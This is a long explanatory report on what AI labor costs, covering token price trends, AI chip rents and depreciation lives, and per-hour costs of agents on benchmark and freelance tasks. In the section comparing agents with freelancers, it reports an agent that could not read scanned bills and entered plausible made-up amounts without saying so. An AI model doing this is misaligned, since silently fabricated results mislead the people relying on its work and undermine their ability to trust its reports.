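Epoch AI supports the estimate with results on FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same share. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. That is a little over fivefold a year, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

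The number of tokens fell almost ninefold while the total cost fell only threefold, so the price per token must have roughly tripled. A chart of token prices would have shown a steep rise while the cost of solving the problems was falling. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, a daily average of token prices across many sellers, has the same limitation because it can rise when customers move to better models, even if every level of ability is getting cheaper.

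Several improvements contribute to the fall. Developers now train small models that match older large ones, often by distillation, which means training the small model to imitate a large one's answers. They have also trained models to reason in fewer words. Better software produces more tokens on the same chip. For example, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per dollar.

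Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt that the trend will continue at this pace or apply to all work. A capable general agent probably needs a model of some minimum size, however well developers train it. Heavily distilled models also seem to fail more often on unfamiliar problems. They do especially well on benchmarks, so a measure based on benchmarks may exaggerate the fall. Epoch AI thinks its earlier estimate of token price trends probably had this problem, and that it also didn't account for reasoning models. The problem is serious for forecasts of AI labor because an employer needs a model that can handle the unusual cases in a job, and a cheap model that matches an expensive one on a test may not be able to.

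Buyers also get the full fall in prices only if they change models regularly. A firm that stays with one model pays whatever its seller decides to charge, and sellers sometimes raise prices, as DeepSeek did in August 2026. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, found that the cheapest suitable open model cost about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model, although closed models were still cheaper at some levels of ability. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, a firm that pays five times the lowest price is eight to twelve months behind the trend.

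### How tokens get cheaper while chips get dearer

The computing cost of a task is the rent per chip-hour times the number of chip-hours the task takes. If rents rise 40% in a year, the chip-hours must fall sevenfold for the cost to fall fivefold, and fourteenfold for it to fall tenfold. Smaller models and better software reduce chip-hours by raising the number of tokens a chip produces per hour, and shorter reasoning reduces them by lowering the number of tokens a task needs.

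A new chip can lower the cost of tokens even though it rents for more than an old one. Ornn calculated the computing cost per million output tokens for two openly available models, using rents from September 1, 2026. Llama 2 70B uses all its weights for every token, while gpt-oss-120b uses only a small part of its weights. The "full" columns assume the chip always runs at top speed, and the others show Ornn's more realistic base case.

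| Chip | Llama 2 70B, full | Llama 2 70B, base case | gpt-oss-120b, full | gpt-oss-120b, base case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | $0.28 | $0.75 | $0.12 | $0.29 |
| H100 (2022) | $0.26 | $0.68 | $0.27 | $0.64 |
| B200 (2024) | $0.16 | $0.39 | $0.15 | $0.47 |

The B200 cost about twice as much to rent as the H100 that month, yet its tokens were 27% to 44% cheaper. The old A100 produced the cheapest tokens for gpt-oss-120b, but Ornn cautions that its A100 and H100 figures for that model come from different setups. The difference between the full and base cases for any one chip is larger than the difference between the H100 and the B200, so how fully a seller uses its chips can matter more than which of the two it rents.

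A shortage can cancel the savings from a better chip. In the full case for Llama 2 70B, the B200's tokens stay cheaper than the H100's until its rent rises by more than about 60% relative to the H100's. The B200's rent went from 2.1 times the H100's in Ornn's prices for September 7 to 3.2 times in EconoTimes' prices for November 28, a relative rise of 57%. The two sources may not measure quite the same thing, but if they are comparable, nearly all the saving had gone to the chips' owners by November 28.

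Cheaper tokens can push rents up, because firms then move more work to AI. SemiAnalysis argues that customers gain five to ten times what they spend on AI tools, so rents could rise much further before they cut back. SemiAnalysis sells data to this industry and helps arrange rentals, so it is not neutral, but the months in early 2026 when rental computing was sold out support at least part of its argument. Higher rents also make it worthwhile to run older chips for longer.

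### Forecasts that use only one trend

Suppose the computing for a task now costs ten times what a person would be paid to do it. A forecaster who considers only hardware, and assumes that computing per dollar improves by 27% a year as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did, would expect the computing to cost no more than the person in about nine and a half years. With Epoch AI's five- to tenfold annual fall, it would take 12 to 17 months. A forecaster who extrapolated only the rise in rents since October 2025 would expect the computing always to cost more than the person.

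Using only the token trend is a much smaller mistake, but it assumes that rents behave as they did when Epoch AI made its measurements. During the eight months of the FrontierMath comparison, one-year H100 contracts became slightly cheaper. If rents instead rose 40% every year and sellers passed on the whole increase, a fivefold yearly fall in token prices would become 3.6-fold, and a tenfold fall would become sevenfold. The wait in the example would grow by about two months with the tenfold fall and four and a half months with the fivefold fall. Epoch AI's caveats could matter more. If benchmarks overstate how well small models do real work, and the true price fall for that work is only threefold a year, the wait is 25 months even if rents don't rise.

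Forecasters can also count the same progress twice. Epoch AI's estimate already includes better chips, so anyone who multiplies it by a separate 27% annual improvement in hardware will underestimate the cost of AI labor by a factor of 3.3 after five years.

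## How long does an AI chip stay worth running?

The number of years a chip works affects its hourly cost in much the same way as the number of hours it runs each year. The example chip in the first section lasts five years, but estimates for real AI chips range from one year to nine, partly because people mean different things by a chip's life. Its physical life ends when it breaks. Its economic life lasts as long as it earns more than it costs to keep running. Its book life is the period over which the owner's accounts write off its price.

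### Do the chips wear out?

In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues that AI chips have a life of one to three years, partly because of physical wear. Kshirsagar cites an unnamed Google architect who thought heat and electrical stress would limit chips kept 60% to 70% busy to one or two years, or three at most.

A widely quoted statistic from Meta gives this only weak support. While training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days. Faulty chips or their memory caused 220 of them, a rate of about nine a year for every hundred chips. But Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Meta was counting interruptions, and that most memory errors clear after a restart. Operators of a research cluster called Delta counted the cards they replaced, which came to 0.36% of their A100s a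 year and 0.82% of their H100s, though the H100 figure rests on only two cards in under five months. Oak Ridge National Laboratory kept 27,756 older V100 chips more than 80% busy for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that a chip can detect but not correct.

Cloud companies also keep chips for a long time. Zeoli reports that Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. The chips still worked in both cases. These records are much better evidence than one anonymous estimate, so wear probably isn't what limits an AI chip's life.

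### What companies put in their accounts

Most large owners use straight-line depreciation, which means charging an equal part of the price against profit each year. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the example of $1 billion of servers, for which the yearly expense is $200 million with a book life of five years and $167 million with six. The company has already paid the $1 billion either way.

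The large cloud companies lengthened the book lives of their hardware between 2020 and 2024. The table combines the history in theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation* with Sean's list of the latest annual reports.

| Company | Server life in 2019 | Server life in 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 years | 6 years | 5 years for some, 6 for the rest |
| Alphabet | 4 years | 6 years | generally 6 years |
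| Microsoft | 4 years | up to 6 years | 2 to 6 years |
| Meta | n/a | n/a | 5 to 5.5 years |
| CoreWeave | n/a | 6 years | 6 years |

Amazon made the change in three steps. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* collects what the company told investors about the later ones. Amazon credited the 2022 step to improvements in its hardware, software and data centers. The 2024 step reduced that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion. In January 2025, Amazon moved some servers and networking equipment back to five years because of the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. This added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early.

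From the same date, Meta instead lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

Sean's list, from October 2026, includes no later change to server lives. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* notes that Microsoft's report for the year to June 2026 has the same range as the two before it. Starting in July 2026, Microsoft lengthened the book life of its data-center and office buildings from 15 to 25 years, according to CFO Dive, but that change doesn't apply to the chips inside them.

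None of these companies reports AI chips separately. Their figures cover all servers, including ordinary ones that may well be useful for six years, so a book life could be right on average but too long for AI chips. Specialist AI clouds also differ. CoreWeave uses six years, while theCUBE Research lists Lambda at five and Nebius at four.

### The case for three years

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, accused the large cloud companies of inflating their profits by using long book lives for their AI chips. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the practice would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), his estimate assumes that companies actually replace the chips every two to three years.

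The accusation of fraud is hard to sustain. Under American accounting rules, each company estimates how long it will use its own equipment, and it may revise that estimate when it learns more. Cooper adds that two companies with the same chips can properly choose different useful lives. Amazon has to attract cloud customers who may want the newest hardware, while Meta can use old chips to rank advertisements for as long as they do the job. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should also subtract the expected sale price before spreading the cost, which brings its yearly expense closer to that of a company that keeps its chips longer.

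Burry could still be right about the economics, because a new chip produces more for the same money and electricity, which lowers what customers will pay for an old one. Kshirsagar puts Nvidia's GB200 at four to five times the H100's speed in inference. SemiAnalysis' *AI value capture* reports that Blackwell chips produce 30 times as many tokens per second on demanding work as the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. But that compares Blackwell now with Hopper a year ago, so some of the gain comes from a year of better software, and part of that may help the old chips too. In Ornn's calculations for Llama 2 70B, described in the previous section, the newer chip's tokens were only about 40% cheaper.

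*Depreciation* (DSHR, 2025) compares AI chips with Bitcoin mining machines, which had an economic life of about 16 months while their owners wrote them off over five years. The comparison is a useful warning that accounts can overstate how long hardware stays worth running. It is less useful for estimating how many years an AI chip will last, because miners compete for a fixed reward, so every faster machine takes income from the older ones, and a mining machine can do nothing else.

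Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates also arrives at about three years. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports his calculation that an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and a loss of more than $4,400 in its fourth. He considers a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers running costs, depreciation and the cost of capital. That is a sensible test for deciding whether to buy a chip, but an owner has already spent the money and should keep running the chip as long as it brings in more than its power and upkeep cost. If Brightman's loss includes depreciation, the chip may be worth running for much longer than three years. An H100 that cost $30,000, written off evenly over six years, has $5,000 of depreciation a year, which is more than the whole loss.

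### Work for old chips

Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long they find them useful. Cloud companies argue that old chips move on to easier work. As theCUBE Research describes it, a chip trains leading models for its first two years, answers users' requests for the next two, and runs batch jobs that nobody is waiting for in years five and six. theCUBE Research accepts this argument but still expects the large cloud companies to settle on depreciating chips over five years, because Nvidia now releases new designs so often.

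*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) summarizes a note from the research firm Alpine Macro, which found that Google was still fully using its own AI chips after seven or eight years and that better software had made Nvidia's A100 two to three times as fast as at its launch. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, quoted in Blockworks' *Friday charts*, said that A100s the company had shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization. A cloud executive quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* said that his company still used some chips that it had fully written off.

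All these people have an interest in long chip lives. Also, a fully used chip may still earn very little. If an old chip rented for 30 cents an hour and cost 20 cents an hour to run, its owner would keep it busy. The rental price is therefore better evidence of a chip's value than how busy it is.

### What 2026 rents show

CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a follow-up from Kshirsagar's centre at Princeton, proposed using rents to test Nvidia's argument. If demand for older chips were strong, their owners should be able to charge enough to justify what they had paid. The H100's rent had fallen 70%, from over $8 an hour to about $2.50, so CITP concluded that the argument failed. But rents on one-year contracts had fallen far less (see the previous section), and rents then rose. By late November 2026, four years after its release, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, so the test now supports Nvidia's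 argument.

In *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm a16z, Sternstein (2026) put 2026 chip rents 9% to 143% above a straight-line six-year depreciation schedule. The rent data came from Ornn, in which a16z has invested. Ornn also sells protection against falls in chips' resale value (a16z crypto, *Investing in Ornn*), so neither company is a neutral judge of how well chips hold their value.

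The comparison is also weaker evidence for a six-year life than it seems, because a chip's value depends on how many more years it will earn rent, and its current rent doesn't show that. Suppose a chip earns the same rent every year for three years and then nothing. After two years, its rent is still 100% of its starting level, while its value on a six-year depreciation schedule has fallen to 67%. The rent is therefore 50% above the schedule, even though the schedule is twice as long as the chip's economic life.

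The starting rent also greatly affects how far the actual rent is above the schedule. For an H100 that entered service in May 2023, a six-year schedule falls to 42% of its starting level by November 2026. If the schedule starts from the roughly $3.05 that customers were paying on one-year contracts when the chip entered service, it falls to $1.27, and the actual rent of $2.95 is 132% higher. If it starts from $6.62, the average of many sellers' prices in the second half of 2023, it falls to $2.76, and the actual rent is only 7% higher.

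A more direct check is to compare an H100's rent with the cost of keeping it on. Based on the earlier sections' figures, electricity and upkeep cost about 20 cents an hour. The building and staff add to that, but the rent would still have to fall a very long way before switching off a working H100 saved money. On this evidence, two to three years is too short an estimate of how long an H100 stays worth running.

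Resale prices have moved in the same direction. In December 2025, National Law Review reported that H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. By mid-2026, Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reported that the H100 had kept nearly 80% of its original value and that the six-year-old A100 had kept most of its value. Blockworks also cites the analyst Azeem Azhar's estimate that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. This doesn't settle the dispute with Burry, because the $21 billion depends on the book lives he disputes. If most of the hardware is new and companies halved those lives, depreciation would nearly double and exceed the revenue.

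### When power is scarce

An owner may have good reason to replace a chip that still earns money. Brightman points out that cloud companies are short of electricity and want as much computing as possible from each watt. An old chip takes up power that a more efficient one could use.

Suppose two new chips use as much power as three H100s. At late-November rents, the three H100s bring in $8.85 an hour, and the two new chips would bring in $19.04 if each rented at the B200's $9.52. If each new chip has the same price and upkeep as the example chip, which come to $1.68 an hour over five years of continuous use, the owner has $15.68 an hour left after paying for both. Replacing the H100s therefore makes sense for an owner who can get the new chips but not more power. An owner with spare power would keep all five chips.

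The three H100s could still work somewhere else, but moving them may be difficult. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026) finds that owners rarely dismantle or move a rack after installing it. The AI clouds CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale also have loan agreements that prevent them from selling their AI servers in the ordinary course of business. If a chip stays where it is, its economic life depends mainly on what customers at that site will pay after the first contract ends.

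### Why the shortage may end

Current rents come from a shortage, and companies are spending heavily on new supply. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Together they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

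Much of what companies have already paid for isn't in use yet. Amazon (2026) reported $71.7 billion of construction in progress at the end of 2025, up from $46.6 billion a year before. Not all of it is for AI, but any new AI servers it includes will compete with older ones once the new ones are running.

Demand could keep up with this supply, as it did in early 2026. But H100 contract rents fell by almost half between early 2023 and October 2025, even though AI use was growing fast, and the reports of unsold servers in November 2026 may be an early sign of another fall. Rajgopal (2026) warns in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the market for used AI chips is thin and that a snapshot taken during a shortage or a glut can mislead. Low rents in late 2025 made a three-year life look plausible, but a year later high rents make even six years look like a cautious estimate. A forecast that covers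 several years should probably allow for both high and low rents.

### The cost of three years and of six

Under the capital cost formula from the first section, a $50,000 chip that has to earn 10% a year costs $2.30 an hour if it lasts three years and $1.31 if it lasts six. Halving the life multiplies the hourly cost by 1.75. The factor would be 2 if the owner needed no return, but the required return makes up a larger share of the total cost over six years than over three.

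The next table includes the 17 cents for upkeep and 11 cents for power from the first section. The chip runs all year in every row and has no resale value in all but one.

| Years in use | Capital per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.28 | $6.56 |
| 2 | $3.29 | $3.57 |
| 3 | $2.30 | $2.58 |
| 3, then sold for half its price | $1.43 | $1.72 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.79 |
| 6 | $1.31 | $1.60 |
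| 9 | $0.99 | $1.28 |

Once upkeep and power are included, a chip that lasts three years costs only about 1.6 times as much per hour as one that lasts six. Each added year saves less than the last. Extending a chip's life from three years to six saves 98 cents an hour, while extending it from six to nine saves 32 cents. The lower half of Kshirsagar's range matters most, since a chip that lasted only one year would cost four times as much per hour as one that lasted six.

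Resale value can remove the difference completely. To include it, the owner subtracts a yearly amount from the capital cost:

yearly saving from resale = S · r / ((1 + r)^L − 1)

S is the sale price, r the cost of capital and L the number of years before the sale. If the example chip sells for 57% of its original price after three years, using it for three years costs the same per hour as using it for six and then scrapping it. Resale prices were below that level in late 2025 and above it in mid-2026. Assuming a three-year life with no resale value means assuming that the chip is worthless to everyone after three years, which is a much stronger claim than that its first owner will want a newer one.

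These figures also give an hour in the sixth year the same value as an hour in the first. Zeoli argues that a chip earns most of its money early, which straight-line depreciation doesn't reflect. Suppose its rent falls by 20% a year, about the pace of H100 contracts from early 2023 to October 2025. To recover the $50,000 and the 10% return over six years, the owner needs about $2.01 an hour in the first year and 66 cents in the sixth, before upkeep and power. If the chip lasts only three years, the first-year figure is $2.78, about 1.4 times as much. The difference isn't larger because the later years bring in little money. When old chips lose value quickly, it matters less exactly when the owner switches them off, but computing on a new chip costs more than the six-year average.

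If a chip's life is three years rather than six, AI labor costs about 20 cents more per human-equivalent hour when that hour takes 0.2 chip-hours, and about $3.50 more when it takes 3.6.

### What a depreciation schedule can change

Choosing a different book life doesn't change what AI labor costs, because the company pays the same amount for the same chips and they do the same work. But it can change the company's reported figures. When Microsoft changed the book life of its buildings, it classified more of its future data-center leases as operating leases, which it doesn't count as capital spending. Its expected capital spending for 2026 fell from about $190 billion to about $175 billion with no change to its investment plans, according to techstock01, in *Microsoft*.

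Book lives may still affect prices indirectly. Kshirsagar argues that long book lives make AI look more profitable than it is, which lets large companies sell it cheaply while customers are choosing a supplier. In his example, Microsoft spends $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure, half of it on computing hardware. Spreading the cost of one year's hardware over three years adds about $13 billion to each year's expenses, while spreading it over six adds about $6.5 billion.

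This effect is temporary unless spending keeps growing. If Microsoft bought $40 billion of hardware every year, the gap in yearly depreciation between the two schedules would reach $20 billion in the third year and vanish by the sixth, when both schedules would show $40 billion. Higher reported profits also don't give Microsoft any extra cash to subsidize anyone. They lead to lower prices only if managers or investors give more weight to profit than to cash, and theCUBE Research advises investors to give more weight to cash.

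Lending is a more concrete way for a depreciation schedule to affect rents. CoreWeave's lenders agreed to a six-year straight-line schedule with no resale value at the end, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That schedule leaves half the purchase price on the books after three years, while a three-year schedule would leave none. A lender that relies on the higher value may lend more, which lets the borrower buy more chips. If the chips later earn less than the lender expected, the owner and the lender lose money, but the extra chips will still have lowered rents for everyone who uses them.

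### Good for owners, bad for tenants

High rents lengthen a chip's economic life, because an owner keeps old hardware running as long as someone pays enough to use it. High rents also make AI labor more expensive for anyone who rents chips. A forecaster who sees six-year-old chips still in use might lower the estimated cost of computing because the hardware lasts longer, and miss that the shortage keeping those chips in use has made each hour of chip time more expensive.

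The increase in rent can easily affect costs more than a longer chip life does. Using the example chip for six years instead of five lowers its owner's cost from $1.79 to $1.60 an hour, or 11%. The 38% rise in one-year H100 contract prices between October 2025 and March 2026 raises a renter's computing cost per human-equivalent hour from $6.12 to $8.46, if each such hour takes 3.6 chip-hours.

In a glut, owners retire chips earlier and tenants pay less. Cape Fear Advisors describes a floor and a ceiling for the rent of an installed chip. The floor is the cost of running the chip, since the owner could otherwise switch it off, and the ceiling is what the customer would pay to produce the same computing itself. An H100 near the floor might rent for only a few tens of cents an hour. Its owner would never recover the purchase price, and Burry would have been right about the investment, but a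 firm renting the chip would get AI labor more cheaply than anyone would estimate from the purchase price.

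## What do AI agents cost today per hour of human work?

A buyer can estimate the hourly cost of an AI agent without making assumptions about chips, by dividing the bill for a finished task by the hours the task would take a person. When agents succeed, the result is usually a few dollars an hour or less, compared with $100 or more for a software engineer. But researchers disagree about whether this hourly cost rises as agents take on longer tasks, and buyers also have to pay for failed attempts and for checking the work.

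### Hourly costs from METR's chart

METR rates AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years. In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the cost of these tasks had grown even faster. If the length of the tasks agents can handle and the cost per task both triple each year, an hour of work still costs the same. If the cost grows faster than the length, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

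METR's total spending couldn't settle this, because METR runs each model until more spending stops helping, and sometimes well past that point. Ord instead used a chart from METR's report on GPT-5. It plots the time horizon H that a model reaches against the budget B that it may spend on each task. His hourly cost is

hourly cost = B / H(B)

Ord's "sweet spot" is the budget at which this cost is lowest. At that point, 1% more money lengthens the horizon by 1%. He says diminishing returns set in there, though strictly they set in a little earlier. His "saturation point" is the larger budget at which it takes 10% more money to lengthen the horizon by 1%. Ord admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves look flat.

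| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Anthropic) | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Software engineer | Lowest rate | $120 |

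The last part of each curve is very expensive. GPT-5's figures imply a budget of about $10 for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one. The extra 75 minutes cost $230, or $184 an hour, which is more than the engineer costs.

Ord found that models with longer horizons had higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

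Ord cautioned that the chart was limited evidence. It covers few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive OpenAI model. He suspected that the true costs were several times lower than these estimates, and the two models account for much of the upward trend. In comments on his essay, he said that a subset of METR's data was enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

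### A budget is not a bill

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's published records of individual runs gives much lower costs. For each model, it uses the tasks the model solved that were 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's time horizon. It divides the cost of the tokens used, at list prices, by what a person would earn for the same task. For current leading models, the median ratio was about 3%, or $3.60 per hour of human work if the person earns $120 an hour. The ratio did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

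The two results differ because B is the most a model may spend on a task, and most tasks cost far less. Raising the limit mainly helps with the longest tasks. Above $10 for GPT-5, most of the gain comes from tasks that take a person four to sixteen hours, and these extra successes raise the 50% horizon that METR fits to all its tasks. Ord's method then divides the budget for a task of four hours or more by a horizon of perhaps an hour and a half.

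GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but when it solved tasks of that length, the median cost was $1.29. Across models, Ord's method gives hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median for successful tasks near the horizon. An error that varies this much between models could easily create a false trend or hide a real one.

However, the $1.29 leaves out failed runs, and at the 50% horizon an agent fails as often as it succeeds. If every failed GPT-5 run used up a $10 limit, each success would cost $11.29, including an average of one failure per success. For a 90-minute task that is about $7.50 an hour, close to the $6.70 that Ord's method gives for the same budget. So his figures would be roughly right for an agent whose failed runs always used the full budget. When the reanalysis included failed runs, the median barely changed for most models but rose for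 o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive.

The tasks that agents solve are probably also cheaper than other tasks of the same length. Among solved tasks, the cost ratio even falls as tasks get longer, most likely because agents solve only the easiest long ones. This selection makes 3% too low as an estimate for all work of a given length. It affects the trend less, as long as old and new models benefit from it about equally.

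A test with spending caps avoids some of this problem because failed runs count against the model. The reanalysis estimates the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing for less than a set share of human pay. This length doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap and with caps as low as 1/32 of human pay ($3.75 an hour for the $120 engineer). A firm that enforced the lowest cap would lose at most 3% of human pay on each failed run. For software tasks like METR's, these results are good evidence against Ord's conclusion that affordable use falls behind the trend, at least if inference is the only cost.

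The cost per task can rise quickly while the cost ratio stays flat, because the tasks are longer. METR (2026) cites research by McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improve mainly by completing more kinds of tasks, and more reliably, rather than by completing the same tasks at lower cost. Ord's comparison also leaves out how quickly the same task gets cheaper, as the section on token prices explained.

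Work that passes METR's tests may still be unusable. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark. If the same were true of the tasks in the reanalysis, the cost ratio would double to 6%. That is still small, but it leaves out the cost of paying someone to identify the work that should be rejected.

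### Agents and freelancers on the same tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared freelancers with AI agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or designing a company's web page. They hired three freelancers for each task and gave the same tasks to four agents. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task. An agent built with OpenHands, an open-source program that lets a model use a computer, cost $0.94 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2.39 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, or 3.8% and 9.6% of what the freelancers charged. Unlike the 3% from METR's data, these percentages include failed runs.

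The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some failures were hard to notice. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it entered plausible made-up amounts in a spreadsheet without saying so. A reviewer would have had to compare the spreadsheet with the bills to find out, which is much of the work of the task.

Some of the freelancers used AI themselves. Those who handed it a whole task took 17.7% longer than those who worked without it, partly because they had to check and repair the results. Wang and colleagues add that they may also have had less expertise. Those who used AI only for particular steps worked 24.3% faster. In one case, an agent failed to find the right files, so a person found them and the agent finished the analysis. Together they were 68.7% faster than the person alone. A firm could therefore save much more by choosing which steps to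 hand over than by looking for a cheaper model.

Review and rework also used up most of GPT-5's saving in OpenAI's GDPval test, described in the first section. Newer models' output needs much less rework. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 1,861 on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, where the human baseline is 1,000. These are Elo scores, and on the usual scale an 861-point lead means winning more than 99% of comparisons.

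If experts accepted nearly all of the results, almost the only cost left would be the $86 review of a task worth $361. The work would then be at most 4.2 times cheaper than an expert's, even if the model were free. This assumes employers would agree with the test's judges, who only compare finished documents and don't face the consequences of mistakes in them.

### Bills for the newest models

The most useful recent prices come from *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of long office tasks. It has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks. Agents search through thousands of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. In June 2026, the cost per task varied about 800-fold between models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The next table combines Artificial Analysis' figures with those that Arize, a company that sells tools for evaluating agents, took from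 the same test. The last column assumes that each task would take a person eight hours, which is only a guess based on there being up to five tasks in each simulated week.

| Model | Cost per task | Per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $31 | $3.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $10.40 | $1.30 |
| GLM-5.2 (weights openly available) | $2.40 | $0.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (weights openly available) | $0.04 | $0.005 |

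The best model was the most expensive, and the cheapest models were all much worse. GLM-5.2 scored only slightly below Opus 4.8 at less than a quarter of the price.

Fable 5 looks much more expensive per hour of running time than per hour of human work. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that it took about 28.5 minutes per task, so each hour it ran cost around $65. It may have done 17 hours of human work in that hour, so comparing the $65 with an hourly wage would misleadingly make the agent look barely cheaper than a person.

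Most of the cost was probably for tokens the agent read. Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 tokens per task, which would cost $7 at the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for its successor, Fable 5.1. The other $24 presumably went to reading the files and rereading its own earlier steps. An estimate based only on the tokens an agent writes would miss about three quarters of the cost.

Later models are better and cheaper. The Decoder gives $17.79 a task for Opus 5 and $22.30 for Fable 5, apparently on the same test, and Opus 5 scored higher. Fable 5's figure is well below June's $31, so Artificial Analysis may have changed how it calculates the cost, which makes comparisons between months unreliable. By December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the ranking, ahead of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic recommends for the hardest technical work.

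List prices are a poor guide to these costs. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, a set of tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, at about 40% of the cost per task. Both models had list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the difference must come from how many tokens each used and how much of the input was discounted. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model's cost as $10.85 per task, which would put Astra's at a little over $4 if both figures come from the same version of the index. Fable 5.2's list price was then set 20% below Fable 5.1's, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

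These costs also depend heavily on what counts as success. Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of the AA-Briefcase tasks, so Arize divides the $31 cost per attempt by 3% to get about $1,000 per fully correct result. But many documents that miss one requirement are still useful, and a person might miss one too. The $1,000 also assumes that a buyer would keep paying for new attempts until one was perfect, and could recognize the perfect one for free. A buyer would more likely correct the first draft, so the cost of correcting it matters more than the 3% success rate.

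### What failures and checks add

Suppose an attempt costs $3 and checking it costs $25. The agent succeeds half the time, and when it fails, a person does the task for $100. The expected cost is

$3 + $25 + 0.5 × $100 = $78

The firm would save $2.70 if inference became ten times cheaper, $12.50 if checking took half as long, and $30 if the success rate rose from 50% to 80%.

Dividing everything by the person's pay gives a general rule:

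expected cost / human pay = r + v + (1 − p)

Trying the agent first saves money only if p is greater than r + v, where p is the chance of success, r is the cost ratio of one attempt, and v is the cost of review as a share of human pay. In the example, r is 3% and v is 25%, so the agent has to succeed more than 28% of the time. Free inference would lower that threshold only to 25%, which would hardly change which tasks are worth handing over.

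The firm could also let the agent try again before calling in the person. If each new attempt had the same 50% chance of success, one retry would lower the expected cost to $67, and retrying until an attempt succeeded would lower it to $56. But an agent that has failed a task once may be less likely to succeed on the next attempt, and a retry with less than a 28% chance of success costs more than it saves on average.

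Cheaper inference matters much more when software can check the work. If a $1 automatic test replaces the $25 review, retrying until success costs $8, and three quarters of that is inference. This probably helps explain why agents were adopted early in programming, where developers often have tests to run. Some review is still needed, because maintainers would reject half of the code that passes the tests.

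Reviewers also miss some failures. If the reviewer in the example misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs the firm $1,000, the expected cost rises from $78 to $123, and the firm would do better to give the task to the person. METR makes the related point that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%.

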